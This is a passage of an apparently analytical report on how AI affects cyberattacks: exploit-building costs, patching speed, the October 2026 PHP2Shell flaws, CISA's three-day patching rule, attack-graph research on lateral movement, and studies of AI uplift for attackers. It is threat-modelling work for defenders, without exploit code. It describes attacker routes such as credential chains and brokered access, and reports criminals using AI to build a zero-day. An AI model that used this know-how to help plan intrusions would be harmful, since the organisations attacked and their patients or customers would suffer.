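The number of real exploits can rise even as the acceptance rate falls. If GitHub entries grew at the same pace as the team's overall workload, accepted entries rose by over 20% and rejected ones by more than half. Peterson warns that many commercial security products treat GitHub code as a sign of risk without checking it. Fake exploits could therefore lead defenders to focus on the wrong flaws.

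Public exploit code is also a poor guide to what attackers have. People post fake exploits for attention or to improve a résumé, and anyone with a working exploit has good reasons to keep it private or sell it.

The AI-assisted zero-day that Google reported in May is a rare look at that private supply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports high confidence that an AI model helped criminals find the flaw and build the exploit. The code contained signs of AI authorship, including an invented severity score. The exploit targeted a popular open-source administration tool and worked only with a valid login, so the criminals would still have needed stolen passwords for every victim.

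Accounts differ on why the planned mass attack did not go ahead. Google says its discovery of the exploit "may have prevented its use". The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* states this as fact. It also credits Google's AI tool Big Sleep with finding the flaw, but Google's report does not. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors in implementing the exploit probably interfered with its use. If so, AI had given them a new flaw and an exploit, but not a reliable attack.

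Google's analysts saw some attackers using AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make exploits more reliable before using them. A North Korean group, APT45, sent thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check that exploits for them worked. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that there are probably many more AI-built zero-days than the one his team traced. That is plausible, but one confirmed case can't show how common they are.

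### How far has the bottleneck fallen?

Writing the first working exploit for a known flaw used to take an expert weeks. It now takes hours or days of computing if the attacker can copy the software and test it freely. The drop is probably greatest where every copy behaves the same way, as with smart contracts and simple logic mistakes in web applications. Browsers and operating systems remain harder to exploit because of their protections, which defeated most of the AI-built exploits in ExploitGym. Astra's results suggest that this defensive advantage is shrinking.

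The evidence is thinnest for industrial equipment and medical devices. Xiao and colleagues expect these systems to become even more exposed because their owners patch slowly, but neither of Anthropic's studies tested them. An attacker may also struggle to get the right device to practice on.

In the previous section's example of the work-averse model, an exploit that cost $130,000 had to open 100,000 machines to break even. At $2,000, it would have to open only about 1,500. If it worked on only 18% of machines, as in the dental example, the attacker would need to try it on about 8,500. Poor reliability would still make many flaws in obscure programs unprofitable to exploit, but far fewer than the $130,000 cost did.

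## How much does access to vulnerable systems limit attackers?

Even a perfect exploit works only on an unpatched machine that runs the vulnerable software and that the attacker can reach. Criminals who will take any victim can usually find enough of these machines, and they can also buy access or use a stolen password. Access limits attackers more when they target one particular organisation or when their victims patch quickly.

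Suppose 1,000 dental practices use the flawed booking program. Of these, 600 have put its server on the internet, and 80% of the 600 haven't installed the patch by the time a gang has an exploit. The gang then has 480 possible victims, before allowing for the exploit's failures. If the gang builds the exploit faster, more of the 600 may still be unpatched, but it can't attack the other 400 practices without first finding another way into their networks.

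### How breaches begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. In breaches that didn't come from employees' errors or misuse, attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of cases, phishing in 16%, and stolen credentials in 13%. Software flaws ranked first for the first time in the report's 19-year history; their share was 20% a year earlier.

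Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. Verizon now has a separate category for pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to trick someone into helping, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon's 2026 DBIR* (2026). Pretexting accounts for 6% of breaches. Even if all of those had previously counted as credential abuse, the combined share would be only 19%, so software flaws would still be the most common way in. But attackers also use passwords after they get in, and credential abuse occurred at some point in 39% of breaches, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

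AI discovery of vulnerabilities probably didn't cause the rise in attacks that exploit them. Verizon's data end in autumn 2025, before the newest AI models were released, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow and incomplete patching.

The shares also give a rough idea of how much AI could increase breaches. If AI doubled the number of breaches through flaws and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by 31%. The increase would be 38% in manufacturing but only 20% in healthcare, where flaws are a less common way in. These increases would be smaller if some of the attackers exploiting flaws would otherwise have used phishing or stolen passwords.

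### How slowly owners patch

Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. The typical organisation also had 50% more listed flaws to fix.

The 26% fix rate and the 43-day median repair time must measure different things, because half the flaws can't be fixed by day 43 if owners never finish fixing three-quarters of them. The median may leave out flaws that are still open, or it may count individual machines, while the 26% counts only flaws fixed on every affected machine. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* warns that average repair times commonly leave out open flaws, which makes patching look faster than it is.

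Security Point Break reports that system owners fixed 63.7 million individual instances of flaws in 2025, about 30% more than in 2024. But the total number of instances grew by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million.

### Buying a way in

An attacker without an exploit can buy access from initial access brokers, who break into organisations or collect stolen passwords. According to Help Net Security, this lets ransomware gangs concentrate on what happens after entry.

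The market seems to be growing. According to the training organisation SANS, Mandiant found that "prior compromise", where an attacker enters through somebody else's earlier break-in, rose from 15% to 30% of the entry routes in its investigations. This category doesn't show how the first intruder got in. Some must have used a software flaw, so such statistics can understate the importance of flaws.

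Another widely quoted figure is weaker evidence. SpyCloud's *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* notes that 73% of ransomware victims had suffered a leak of credentials, or an infection with password-stealing software, in the previous year. Half of those victims had one within the 95 days before the attack. SpyCloud, which sells protection against such leaks, sees this as proof that stolen passwords lead to ransomware. But small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year. If seven leaks fall at random over a year, there is an 88% chance that at least one falls within any given 95 days. Without the same figures for organisations that escaped ransomware, we can't tell whether the leaks led to the attacks.

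Brokers also make patching less protective. A patch fixes the flaw but doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. A broker can use a new exploit on hundreds of organisations in the first week and sell the access months later, after every victim has installed the patch. For gangs that buy access, AI that finds flaws would matter mainly by making access cheaper or more plentiful.

### Who loses most when exploits arrive sooner?

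Suppose that many reachable systems share a flaw, and that owners patch at a constant rate, fixing half of the remaining systems every *h* days. The share still open *t* days after the patch comes out is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

The table compares an exploit that takes two weeks to build with one that takes half a day, which is closer to what AI achieved in the tests described earlier.

| Time in which owners patch half the systems | Still open on day 14 | Still open after half a day | Increase in targets |
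|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 80% | 99% | 1.2 times |
| 3 days | 4% | 89% | 23 times |

Faster exploit-building therefore helps attackers most against organisations that patch quickly. These organisations were almost safe from an attacker who needed two weeks to build an exploit, but they lose most of that protection when the attacker works faster. Organisations that patch slowly were already exposed to the slower attacker.

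Organizations that patch quickly are still better off than those that patch slowly, especially if the attacker can't use the exploit immediately. If a gang has an exploit after half a day but needs another week to reach its targets, only 18% of quickly patched systems are still vulnerable, compared with 89% of slowly patched ones. To get the full benefit of a faster exploit, the gang also has to speed up the rest of the attack.

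The example assumes that nobody has an exploit before the patch, that the exploit works on every unpatched system, and that owners don't patch faster when they hear of attacks. It also assumes a constant patching rate, which is the least realistic assumption. If owners patched half the remaining systems every 43 days, 89% of systems would still be unpatched after a week, but Security Point Break gives Verizon's figure as 60% to 70%. Some owners evidently patch within days, while others take many months.

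A model with two groups of systems fits better than a constant patching rate. If 42% of systems are in a group that patches half its remaining unpatched machines every three days, and the rest are in a group that takes about seven months to do the same, then 65% of all systems are still unpatched after a week and half after 43 days. An exploit ready on day 14 can reach 57% of systems, and one ready after half a day can reach 95%. The faster exploit therefore reaches two-thirds more systems, compared with a quarter more under the constant rate. A threat model that uses only the 43-day median will therefore underestimate what attackers gain from speed.

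### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October, two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, exposed a large part of the internet at once. PHP's developers released fixes for the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, on 21 October. An attacker could use them to run code on a server without logging in, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026).

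Word of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released. The decoys described in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026) received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the release. Patching speed made no difference to these early attempts because there were no fixes to install yet.

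Many organisations cut off access instead. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily restricted their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and banks and airlines in Japan took services offline (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). These measures protect unpatched systems, but they cause some of the same disruption as an attack.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and millions by the following day. Yet on 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack. Thomas Caspers, the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, told Politico that the flaws seemed harder to exploit than expected and that his agency had expected attackers to move much faster. But a skilled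 team could exploit them. Constantin reported that the security startup Tolmo had built a working exploit in less than a day.

The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of attackers. OffSeq traced the requests in its first 48 hours to only nine internet addresses, one of which sent 269 requests. Its decoys were too simple for anyone to break into, so they could record attempts but not successes.

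By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and taken over 24 firewalls, which led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. So the known damage came from a few valuable network devices, not from the millions of ordinary websites that had caused the alarm.

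In December, Irei was still asking whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria". The small number of known victims could mean that people overreacted, that owners prevented attacks when they rushed to patch or disconnect their servers, or that intruders got into more servers and have kept quiet. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that the extent of successful attacks was unclear in late October. A broker who gained access that week would have had good reason to wait before selling it.

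The case shows that widespread exposure isn't enough to cause widespread harm. For a few hours, a huge number of unpatched servers running the flawed software were reachable from the public internet. The lack of a reliable exploit, or of enough time to use one, limited attackers more than access to targets did.

### CISA's three-day rule

American officials had already decided that patching needed to speed up. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that sets patching deadlines for civilian federal agencies, citing the possibility that AI will shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders couldn't take weeks to patch systems that can be "autonomously exploited en masse".

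The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether the flaw is on the KEV list, whether an attacker could automate every step of exploiting it, and whether the attacker would gain total or only partial control. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains how these factors determine the deadline.

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | On the KEV list, and gives total control |
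| 3 days | Not on the list, but on a public system, easy to automate and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws on the list |
| 60 days | Easy to automate, but gives partial control of a system that outsiders can't reach |
| Next major upgrade | "No" to all four questions |

At one large agency, CISA found that only 1% of cases fell under the three-day deadlines, while more than 60% could wait for an upgrade. The older rule gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, whatever the circumstances. Agencies can get more time by taking a system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

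If an agency spreads its patching evenly over the three days, no systems are still unpatched when an exploit that takes two weeks to build is ready, but 83% are when the exploit takes half a day. The rule's check for intruders is therefore important, because some attackers will get in before the deadline. CISA set a deadline of 29 October for the PHP flaws, eight days after the fixes came out.

It is too early to judge the results, because agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the full timetable. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the American government, has told providers to adopt matching rules by the same date. Private companies do not have to follow the rules, and a dental practice without IT staff would probably struggle to do so.

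### Equipment that stays open

A three-day rule can't help where no patch exists or nobody can install it. The PHP flaws affected versions back to 5.4, but OffSeq lists official fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and adapted fixes for three older ones. Arghire reports that many servers were running outdated versions. Their owners had to replace the software, find other protection or remain exposed.

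Network equipment such as firewalls is a particular problem because it must be exposed to the internet to work. Tenable reports that owners take an average of 36 days to fix half of the flaws on Windows systems but 369 days on network appliances. Ordinary security tools often can't run on these appliances, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), so owners may not notice a break-in. According to the security vendor Eclypsium, JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, reported that half of the critical flaws the bank had dealt with in the past year were on devices at the edge of its network.

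If the number of vulnerable appliances halves every 369 days, 97% are still vulnerable on day 14, so an attacker gains almost nothing by having the exploit two weeks sooner. A cheaper exploit could matter much more, because it can make even uncommon devices worth attacking.

### Will AI-assisted repair outrun AI-assisted attack?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, makes an optimistic case for defenders. Attackers can use a flaw only until somebody fixes it, and defenders who find it first can remove it for good. If developers use AI to search new software before release, attackers may find few easy flaws left. AI could also test patches on a copy of a company's systems, which would reduce the fear that an update will break something, the main reason large organisations delay patching.

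Schneier is less confident about old software. Repairing a flaw often takes broader testing and understanding than finding it, so AI may not be as good at repair. Many internet-connected devices have no security team, and some can't accept updates at all. Defensive AI systems may themselves be open to manipulation. In *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Tenable warns of a "systemic failure" of defence by patching if AI floods owners with new flaws, though Tenable sells an alternative approach and so has an interest in that conclusion. Verizon, by contrast, thinks defenders need "refinement, not revolution".

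Much of this disagreement comes from treating repair as one task. AI could speed up writing patches without helping much with installing them.

The number of flaws open at any time equals the rate at which patches arrive multiplied by the average time each flaw stays open. If an organisation receives one important patch a week and its unpatched flaws have a half-life of 43 days, the average flaw stays open for 62 days, so about nine are open at any time. If AI doubles the number of patches per week, the organisation must halve the average time each flaw stays open to remain at nine.

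According to Verizon, the typical organisation had 1.5 times as many KEV-listed flaws to fix in 2025 as in the previous year, and the median fix took 1.34 times as long. Together, these figures suggest that the number of unfixed flaws at any time roughly doubled, although using medians makes this only an approximation. This was before the surge in AI discovery. For existing software, attackers therefore have the advantage until AI also starts to speed up patch installation.

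If defenders eventually find and fix software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, Schneier expects attackers to turn to deceiving people and using stolen credentials. Phishing, pretexting and credential abuse already account for about a third of the breaches in Verizon's data.

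## What do attack graphs show about movement inside a network?

Researchers study lateral movement with attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take from one machine to others in the same network. These graphs show that an intruder can often use logins and permissions to reach valuable machines without exploiting another software flaw. In such a network, AI that makes flaws easier to exploit helps the attacker little once they are inside. But when researchers tested attack graphs against human attackers, the graphs were poor at predicting which machines would be compromised.

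### How an attack graph works

Suppose a gang controls the front-desk computer at a dental practice and wants the patients' files on a server. In an attack graph, the nodes (points) represent things the attacker has or can do, such as "controls the front-desk computer" or "knows the administrator's password". The edges (arrows) are the steps that lead from one node to another.

Some steps need several conditions. To exploit the server, the gang needs a flaw in it, a network connection to it and a working exploit. The practice can stop this step by removing any one of the three. A goal with several routes is harder to protect. If the gang can get the files either through the flaw or with a stolen password, the practice has to block both. Specialists label a step AND if all its conditions must hold, and a goal OR if any one route is enough.

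An AND step in an attack graph requires every condition to be met, so easily obtained exploits don't help an attacker who has no connection to the server. An OR goal can be reached by any one of several routes, so these exploits help only a little if another route was already easy.

Phillips and Swiler introduced the term "attack graph" in 1998, according to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). A computer builds the graph from templates for different kinds of attack, a detailed description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's abilities and tools. An analyst can represent AI by changing the attacker's profile and rebuilding the graph.

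### From hand-drawn graphs to automatic ones

Security teams used to draw attack graphs by hand, which was impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. Sheyner, Haines and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, which Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprinted in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. In their method, the whole network is in one state at a time, defined by which services are running, which machines can connect, which flaws exist and what the intruder controls. Each attack step changes the state if the conditions for that step hold.

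The analyst then specifies something that should never happen, such as an intruder gaining full control of the database machine without setting off an alarm. A program called a model checker searches for every sequence of steps that leads to that outcome. In the paper's example, the alarm system watched traffic from outside but not traffic between the two machines inside, and it missed some kinds of attack altogether. A graph of only the undetected attacks shows the defender where another sensor would help most.

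Defenders also want to know the smallest set of defences that would block every route. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that finding this set is equivalent to a known hard problem in computer science, and gives a faster method for approximating it.

Tracking the state of a whole network takes much more computation as the network grows, because each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of possible states. Thirty such facts allow more than a billion states. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) avoids this by tracking individual facts instead. It applies rules, each with a list of conditions and a conclusion. For example, if a program has a remotely exploitable flaw and the attacker can send traffic to it, the attacker can run code on that machine. MulVAL adds each conclusion to its list of facts and repeats this until it reaches no new conclusions.

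MulVAL relies on the assumption that attackers never lose anything they have gained. The order of the steps therefore doesn't matter, and the program could analyse a simulated network of 2,000 machines in about 16 seconds. But the assumption also means that the model can't represent a defender removing an intruder from the network.

Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on a small real network with about 700 users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave an outsider a way in. The other three could be used only by someone with access to a workstation, and the administrators trusted everyone who had it. They patched the first flaw and could leave the others, which would have required a restart to fix. Leaving them is safe only as long as no outsider gets a user's password.

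The program can also test the effects of flaws that nobody has found yet. On a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, it took 12 seconds to check what would happen if any one kind of software had an unknown flaw, and 273 seconds to check every pair. A defender could use this to see which flaws would be dangerous before AI finds them.

### Routes that need no flaw

Suppose the dental practice's IT contractor logs in to the front-desk computer to fix a printer, using an account that also has administrator rights on the server. If the gang already controls that computer, it can now act as the contractor and take over the server. This route is open even if every program is fully patched.

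*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) measured how common such routes were in one organisation with nearly 200,000 machines. Its graph had about 350,000 nodes and 4.5 million edges. The edges showed which accounts had logged in to which machines, which accounts belonged to which groups, and which accounts and groups had administrator rights on which machines, and none of them represented a software flaw.

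The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random and calculated how far an intruder could get from each. From 981 of them, the intruder could reach more than 1,000 others. One reason was that some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members.

The Heat-ray system looks for small sets of edges whose removal would split the graph into large separate pieces. It proposes these removals to an administrator and learns from the responses which kinds of changes are practical. The table compares Heat-ray with simpler rules that target the most powerful groups and accounts.

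| Changes made to the graph | Starting points, out of 1,000, that lead to more than 1,000 other machines |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Powerful accounts may log in to only one machine | about 776 |
| Powerful groups lose their administrator rights | about 503 |
| Both simple rules | about 240 |
| One round of Heat-ray | 453 |
| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

The ten rounds involved 1,745 changes, which took less than three hours to choose. The 41 remaining starting points may be hard to eliminate because administrators with important duties have to log in somewhere.

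These figures were calculated from a graph and not tested with a real intruder. Dunagan and colleagues assumed that anyone who logged in to a machine during the 8.5 days of data would do so again. Even when they assumed instead that no login recurred and that each one stopped being useful to an intruder immediately, the median intruder could reach more than 700 machines within a day.

The data come from a single organisation in 2007. At the time, the researchers knew of no such attack inside a large company, but criminals have since used chains of accounts this way, including in a ransomware case that SpecterOps (2025) describes.

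In the organisation that Heat-ray examined, an attacker who had broken into almost any machine didn't need another flaw to spread widely. AI that produced more exploits would have helped with the first break-in but hardly at all with movement afterwards. It might have helped in a different way, by finding the routes. The researchers had the organisation's complete records, while an intruder starts with one machine and has to discover the rest. An attack graph therefore shows what an attacker who knew everything could do, and AI that explores networks well would bring real attackers closer to that limit. (The next section covers how well AI does this in simulated networks.)

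### Putting probabilities on the routes

An ordinary attack graph shows that a route exists, but not how likely an attacker is to get through it. Bayesian attack graphs give each step a probability that depends on whether the attacker has completed the steps before it. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray proposed using these graphs to manage risk because earlier models didn't help people reason about how one compromise leads to another.

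Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 probability of getting into a network. Once inside, the attacker can reach a database through a flaw, which works with probability 0.2, or with a reused password, which works with probability 0.6. Both routes fail with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so at least one works with probability 0.68. The attacker therefore reaches the database with probability 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34.

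If AI raises the flaw's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, the probability that both routes fail is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, and overall success rises to 0.48. The same improvement matters much more if the defender has closed the password route.

| Chance that the flaw works | Overall success with the password route open | Overall success with the password route closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

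With the password route open, AI makes success 1.4 times as likely. With it closed, AI makes success 4.5 times as likely. In general, if entry has probability *e*, the flaw *f* and the password *w*, overall success is

*e* × [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − *w*)]

and raising *f* by some amount raises overall success by *e*(1 − *w*) times that amount. The better the other route already works, the less AI adds.

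In the table, closing the password route cuts the attacker's chance of success from 0.34 to 0.10 before the improvement in AI, but only from 0.48 to 0.45 afterwards. A company that has spent years getting rid of reused passwords could lose most of the benefit if exploits become reliable.

Entry limits this attacker more than either route inside the network. Even if both inside routes always worked, the overall chance of success could not exceed 0.5. If AI instead raised the chance of entry to 0.9 without changing the inside routes, the overall chance of success would be 0.61.

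These figures assume that the steps are independent, which is often false. Companies that neglect patching may also neglect passwords, so the two routes would tend to be open in the same networks. The attacker's overall chance would start at 0.30 instead of 0.34 if the flaw worked only where the password did too, and at 0.40 if the two never worked in the same network. The example also assumes that the attacker tries both routes and that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone.

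Defenders can also update a Bayesian graph with new evidence. If the defender confirms that an intruder has got in, the chance that the intruder will reach the database doubles from 0.34 to 0.68. If the defender could be sure that no one had reached the database, the chance that an intruder had got in would drop from 0.5 to about 0.24. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015) developed efficient methods for both kinds of calculation, before and during an attack, in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*.

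The arithmetic gets harder in real networks because they contain loops. An intruder may be able to go from machine A to machine B and also from B to A, and a standard Bayesian network can't include a loop. In *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020), the realistic test networks produced graphs with 1,053 to 2,341 nodes, and all of them had loops. But simulation could handle graphs of about that size in seconds.

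A bigger problem is that analysts may have little evidence for the probabilities they use. The 0.2 and 0.6 above are invented. EPSS scores can't directly replace them, because they give the chance of an attempt to exploit a vulnerability somewhere in the world, not the chance of success in one network. Invented probabilities are still useful for comparing defences if the ranking stays the same over a wide range of values, but analysts shouldn't use them in a forecast as if they had been measured.

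### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) measures a network's security by *k*, the smallest number of different unknown flaws (zero-days) an attacker would need to reach a given target. A flaw used on two machines counts once. The paper counts flaws because nobody can estimate the probability of a particular unknown flaw.

In the paper's example, an outside attacker wants to control an inner machine behind a firewall. A second machine between them runs a website. Both machines run the same remote-login program, and neither has any known flaws. If outsiders can connect to the login program on the website's machine, one zero-day in that program is enough to compromise both machines, so *k* is 1. If the administrator restricts those connections to approved addresses, the attacker needs two different zero-days, so *k* is 2. An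 ordinary attack graph would show no route in either case, so it would miss this difference.

Changes that seem to make a network safer don't always raise *k* and can even lower it. Running different software on three web servers doesn't raise *k* if the attacker has to break into only one of them. In another example, the attacker needed two zero-days to control a server. Adding a backup server that the attacker also had to control raised *k* to three, left it at two or lowered it to one, depending on where the backup was placed. It fell to one when the backup needed a new opening in the firewall, which gave the attacker a shortcut.

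Wang and colleagues note that a network needs a larger *k* when more zero-days are available. To see how much AI could matter here, suppose that an attacker has a working zero-day for any given program with probability *q*, independently of the others, and that there is only one route to the target. The chance that the attacker has all *k* zero-days the route requires is *q* to the power of *k*.

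| Zero-days needed (*k*) | Chance of success if *q* is 5% | Chance of success if *q* is 50% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 50% | 10 times |
| 2 | 0.25% | 25% | 100 times |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 1,000 times |

When *q* rises, networks with several layers of defence are still safer than those with one, but their risk grows by a larger factor. If *q* rose to 50%, a defender with two layers would need nine to bring the chance of an attacker getting through them all back to 0.25% or below. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which is again doubtful. If half of all attackers had an AI that could find a flaw in anything and the other half could find no flaws, the chance would be 50% however many layers there were.

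Attackers can also get in without zero-days, by using stolen passwords or careless users, but the metric covers these only if the analyst lists them as things the attacker already has. If the analyst assumes that attackers may already control any machine, *k* is zero for every network and the metric is useless. In an organisation like the one in the Heat-ray study, *k* could look reassuring even though a single stolen login would make it irrelevant.

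Computing the exact value of *k* can be impractical for a large network, but checking whether it exceeds a small number is easier. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, also criticises the metric for assuming that the analyst has a complete attack graph. The paper that introduced the metric left testing on real networks to future work, because it would require attack data and the victims' detailed configurations. It notes that attackers have carried out attacks that needed several zero-days, such as the Stuxnet worm, which targeted industrial control systems and used four.

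### How accurate are the predictions?

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, compared MulVAL's predictions with what human attackers achieved. They built networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines, and scanned them for flaws. Two teams of Swedish government and military security specialists then attacked for 48 hours, using only public tools and exploits, and gained full control of 40 machines.

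| MulVAL's prediction of full control | Machines | Machines the attackers took | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had marked as safe as one it had flagged as vulnerable. The 80 machines it flagged included six of the 40 that the attackers took over, while a random selection of 80 would have included about 16.

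This was partly because the scanner had missed the flaws that the attackers used on all 34 "impossible" machines. But when the researchers added those flaws by hand, MulVAL still got 27 of the 34 wrong. Its rules gave an attacker only an ordinary user's access after an exploit from another machine, but these flaws gave full control. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 successes.

Even with that correction, the tool doesn't predict attacks well. When the researchers counted a prediction of any level of access as enough, MulVAL also caught all 40, but it flagged the vast majority of the machines that the attackers hadn't taken. Some of those machines may have been open to attack, and the teams may have run out of time or tried something else. An attack graph with accurate inputs may therefore show reasonably well what is possible but predict poorly what attackers will do in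 two days.

The result rests on less independent evidence than the table suggests, because 24 of the 40 machines were compromised through the same flaw. The networks were also unusual. Some machines had gone a decade without updates, and the simulated users opened every attachment. Sommestad and Sandström urge caution for such reasons, but they argue that well-known flaws should have made prediction easier. They also expect similar tools to share MulVAL's weaknesses. They knew of no earlier test of attack graphs against real attack attempts, although researchers had been publishing on the subject for 17 years.

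Attack graphs have two further limitations for threat modelling. A graph is a snapshot, but people change jobs, install software and log in to new machines every day. Most of the models above also show which routes exist but not how long an attacker needs to follow them, so they would show no benefit from AI that did in an hour what takes a person a week.

Attack graphs also mostly leave out defenders. The 2002 model included alarms, but MulVAL doesn't model an administrator noticing an intruder and disconnecting a machine. Under its assumptions, an AI that was easy to detect would do as well as a stealthy attacker. Leaving out time leads analysts to underestimate AI, while leaving out defenders leads them to overestimate it, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

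### Graphs drawn by language models

Much of what defenders know about attacks is in written reports, which older tools can't easily use. Several recent projects have language models turn such material into graphs. *MM-AttacKG* (2025) builds graphs from threat reports and their images, which earlier methods overlooked, according to the paper. Its graphs show how attacks progress, not every route a given network allows. *GARAGE* (2026) uses public reports about attacks on cars to draw graphs of a whole vehicle, whereas traditional analyses often examine one electronic control unit at a time. *AEGIS* (2026) generates attack paths for large exercises in which defenders practise.

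There is still little evidence about how accurate language models' attack graphs are. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compared graphs by several models with graphs by human experts in five exercises, but only qualitatively. In one exercise, every model identified the flaw. GPT-4o's graph had the same number of nodes and flaws as the expert's but lacked some of the deeper logical links. This is a serious omission for studying movement, because a missing link can hide an entire route. The graphs were also tiny, with around ten nodes in the experts' versions, compared with more than a thousand for a realistic company network.

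*Structured but Fragile* (2026) ran a more systematic test, in which four language models reconstructed seven known attack graphs from partial information. The test had four versions, each giving the models less information than the last, but all four included the exact number of nodes and edges in the correct graph. An analyst who needs a graph of a real network doesn't have those numbers, so a good score would probably overstate how well the models would do in practice.

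Matching a reference graph is also a lower standard than the one MulVAL failed. MulVAL applied its rules correctly but was still wrong about 34 machines, because the scan was incomplete and one of its assumptions was wrong. A graph built by a language model from the same scan would also omit the missing flaws. It might avoid the mistaken assumption, since most of the flaws involved are publicly described as able to give an attacker full control. Researchers could test this by repeating the Swedish experiment with graphs from both MulVAL and language models, using human attackers to check them.

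## How far can AI carry an intrusion by itself?

An attack graph shows which routes an intruder could take through a network, but the intruder still has to find one and follow it. In tests published in December 2026, AI models did this without human help on a hardened, simulated company network, and a typical run of the better model cost $168. In the best-documented real attacks, AI agents did most of the work, but people chose the targets and stepped in at important moments, and many attempts failed.

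The evidence comes from experiments that compare people attacking with and without AI (human uplift studies), tests on simulated networks (cyber ranges), and records of real attacks. Their results can't simply be combined, because the experiments used old models, the ranges had no defenders, and the records mostly cover attackers who got caught.

### What AI did for novices in 2025

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, commissioned the research organisation RAND to test how much AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants worked on cybersecurity challenges, including three complete attack chains. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus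 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

AI made little measurable difference. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, completion rates were higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants, but most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant.

In a trial of this size, AI could have a real effect without the result being statistically significant. Suppose 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about a third of them finished. The margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points either way, so a true gain of 18 points would fail to reach significance more often than not. The harder chains are even less informative, because a task that almost nobody completes can't show whether AI helps.

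The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These figures may understate the gain in speed, because AI probably helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have given up, which would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

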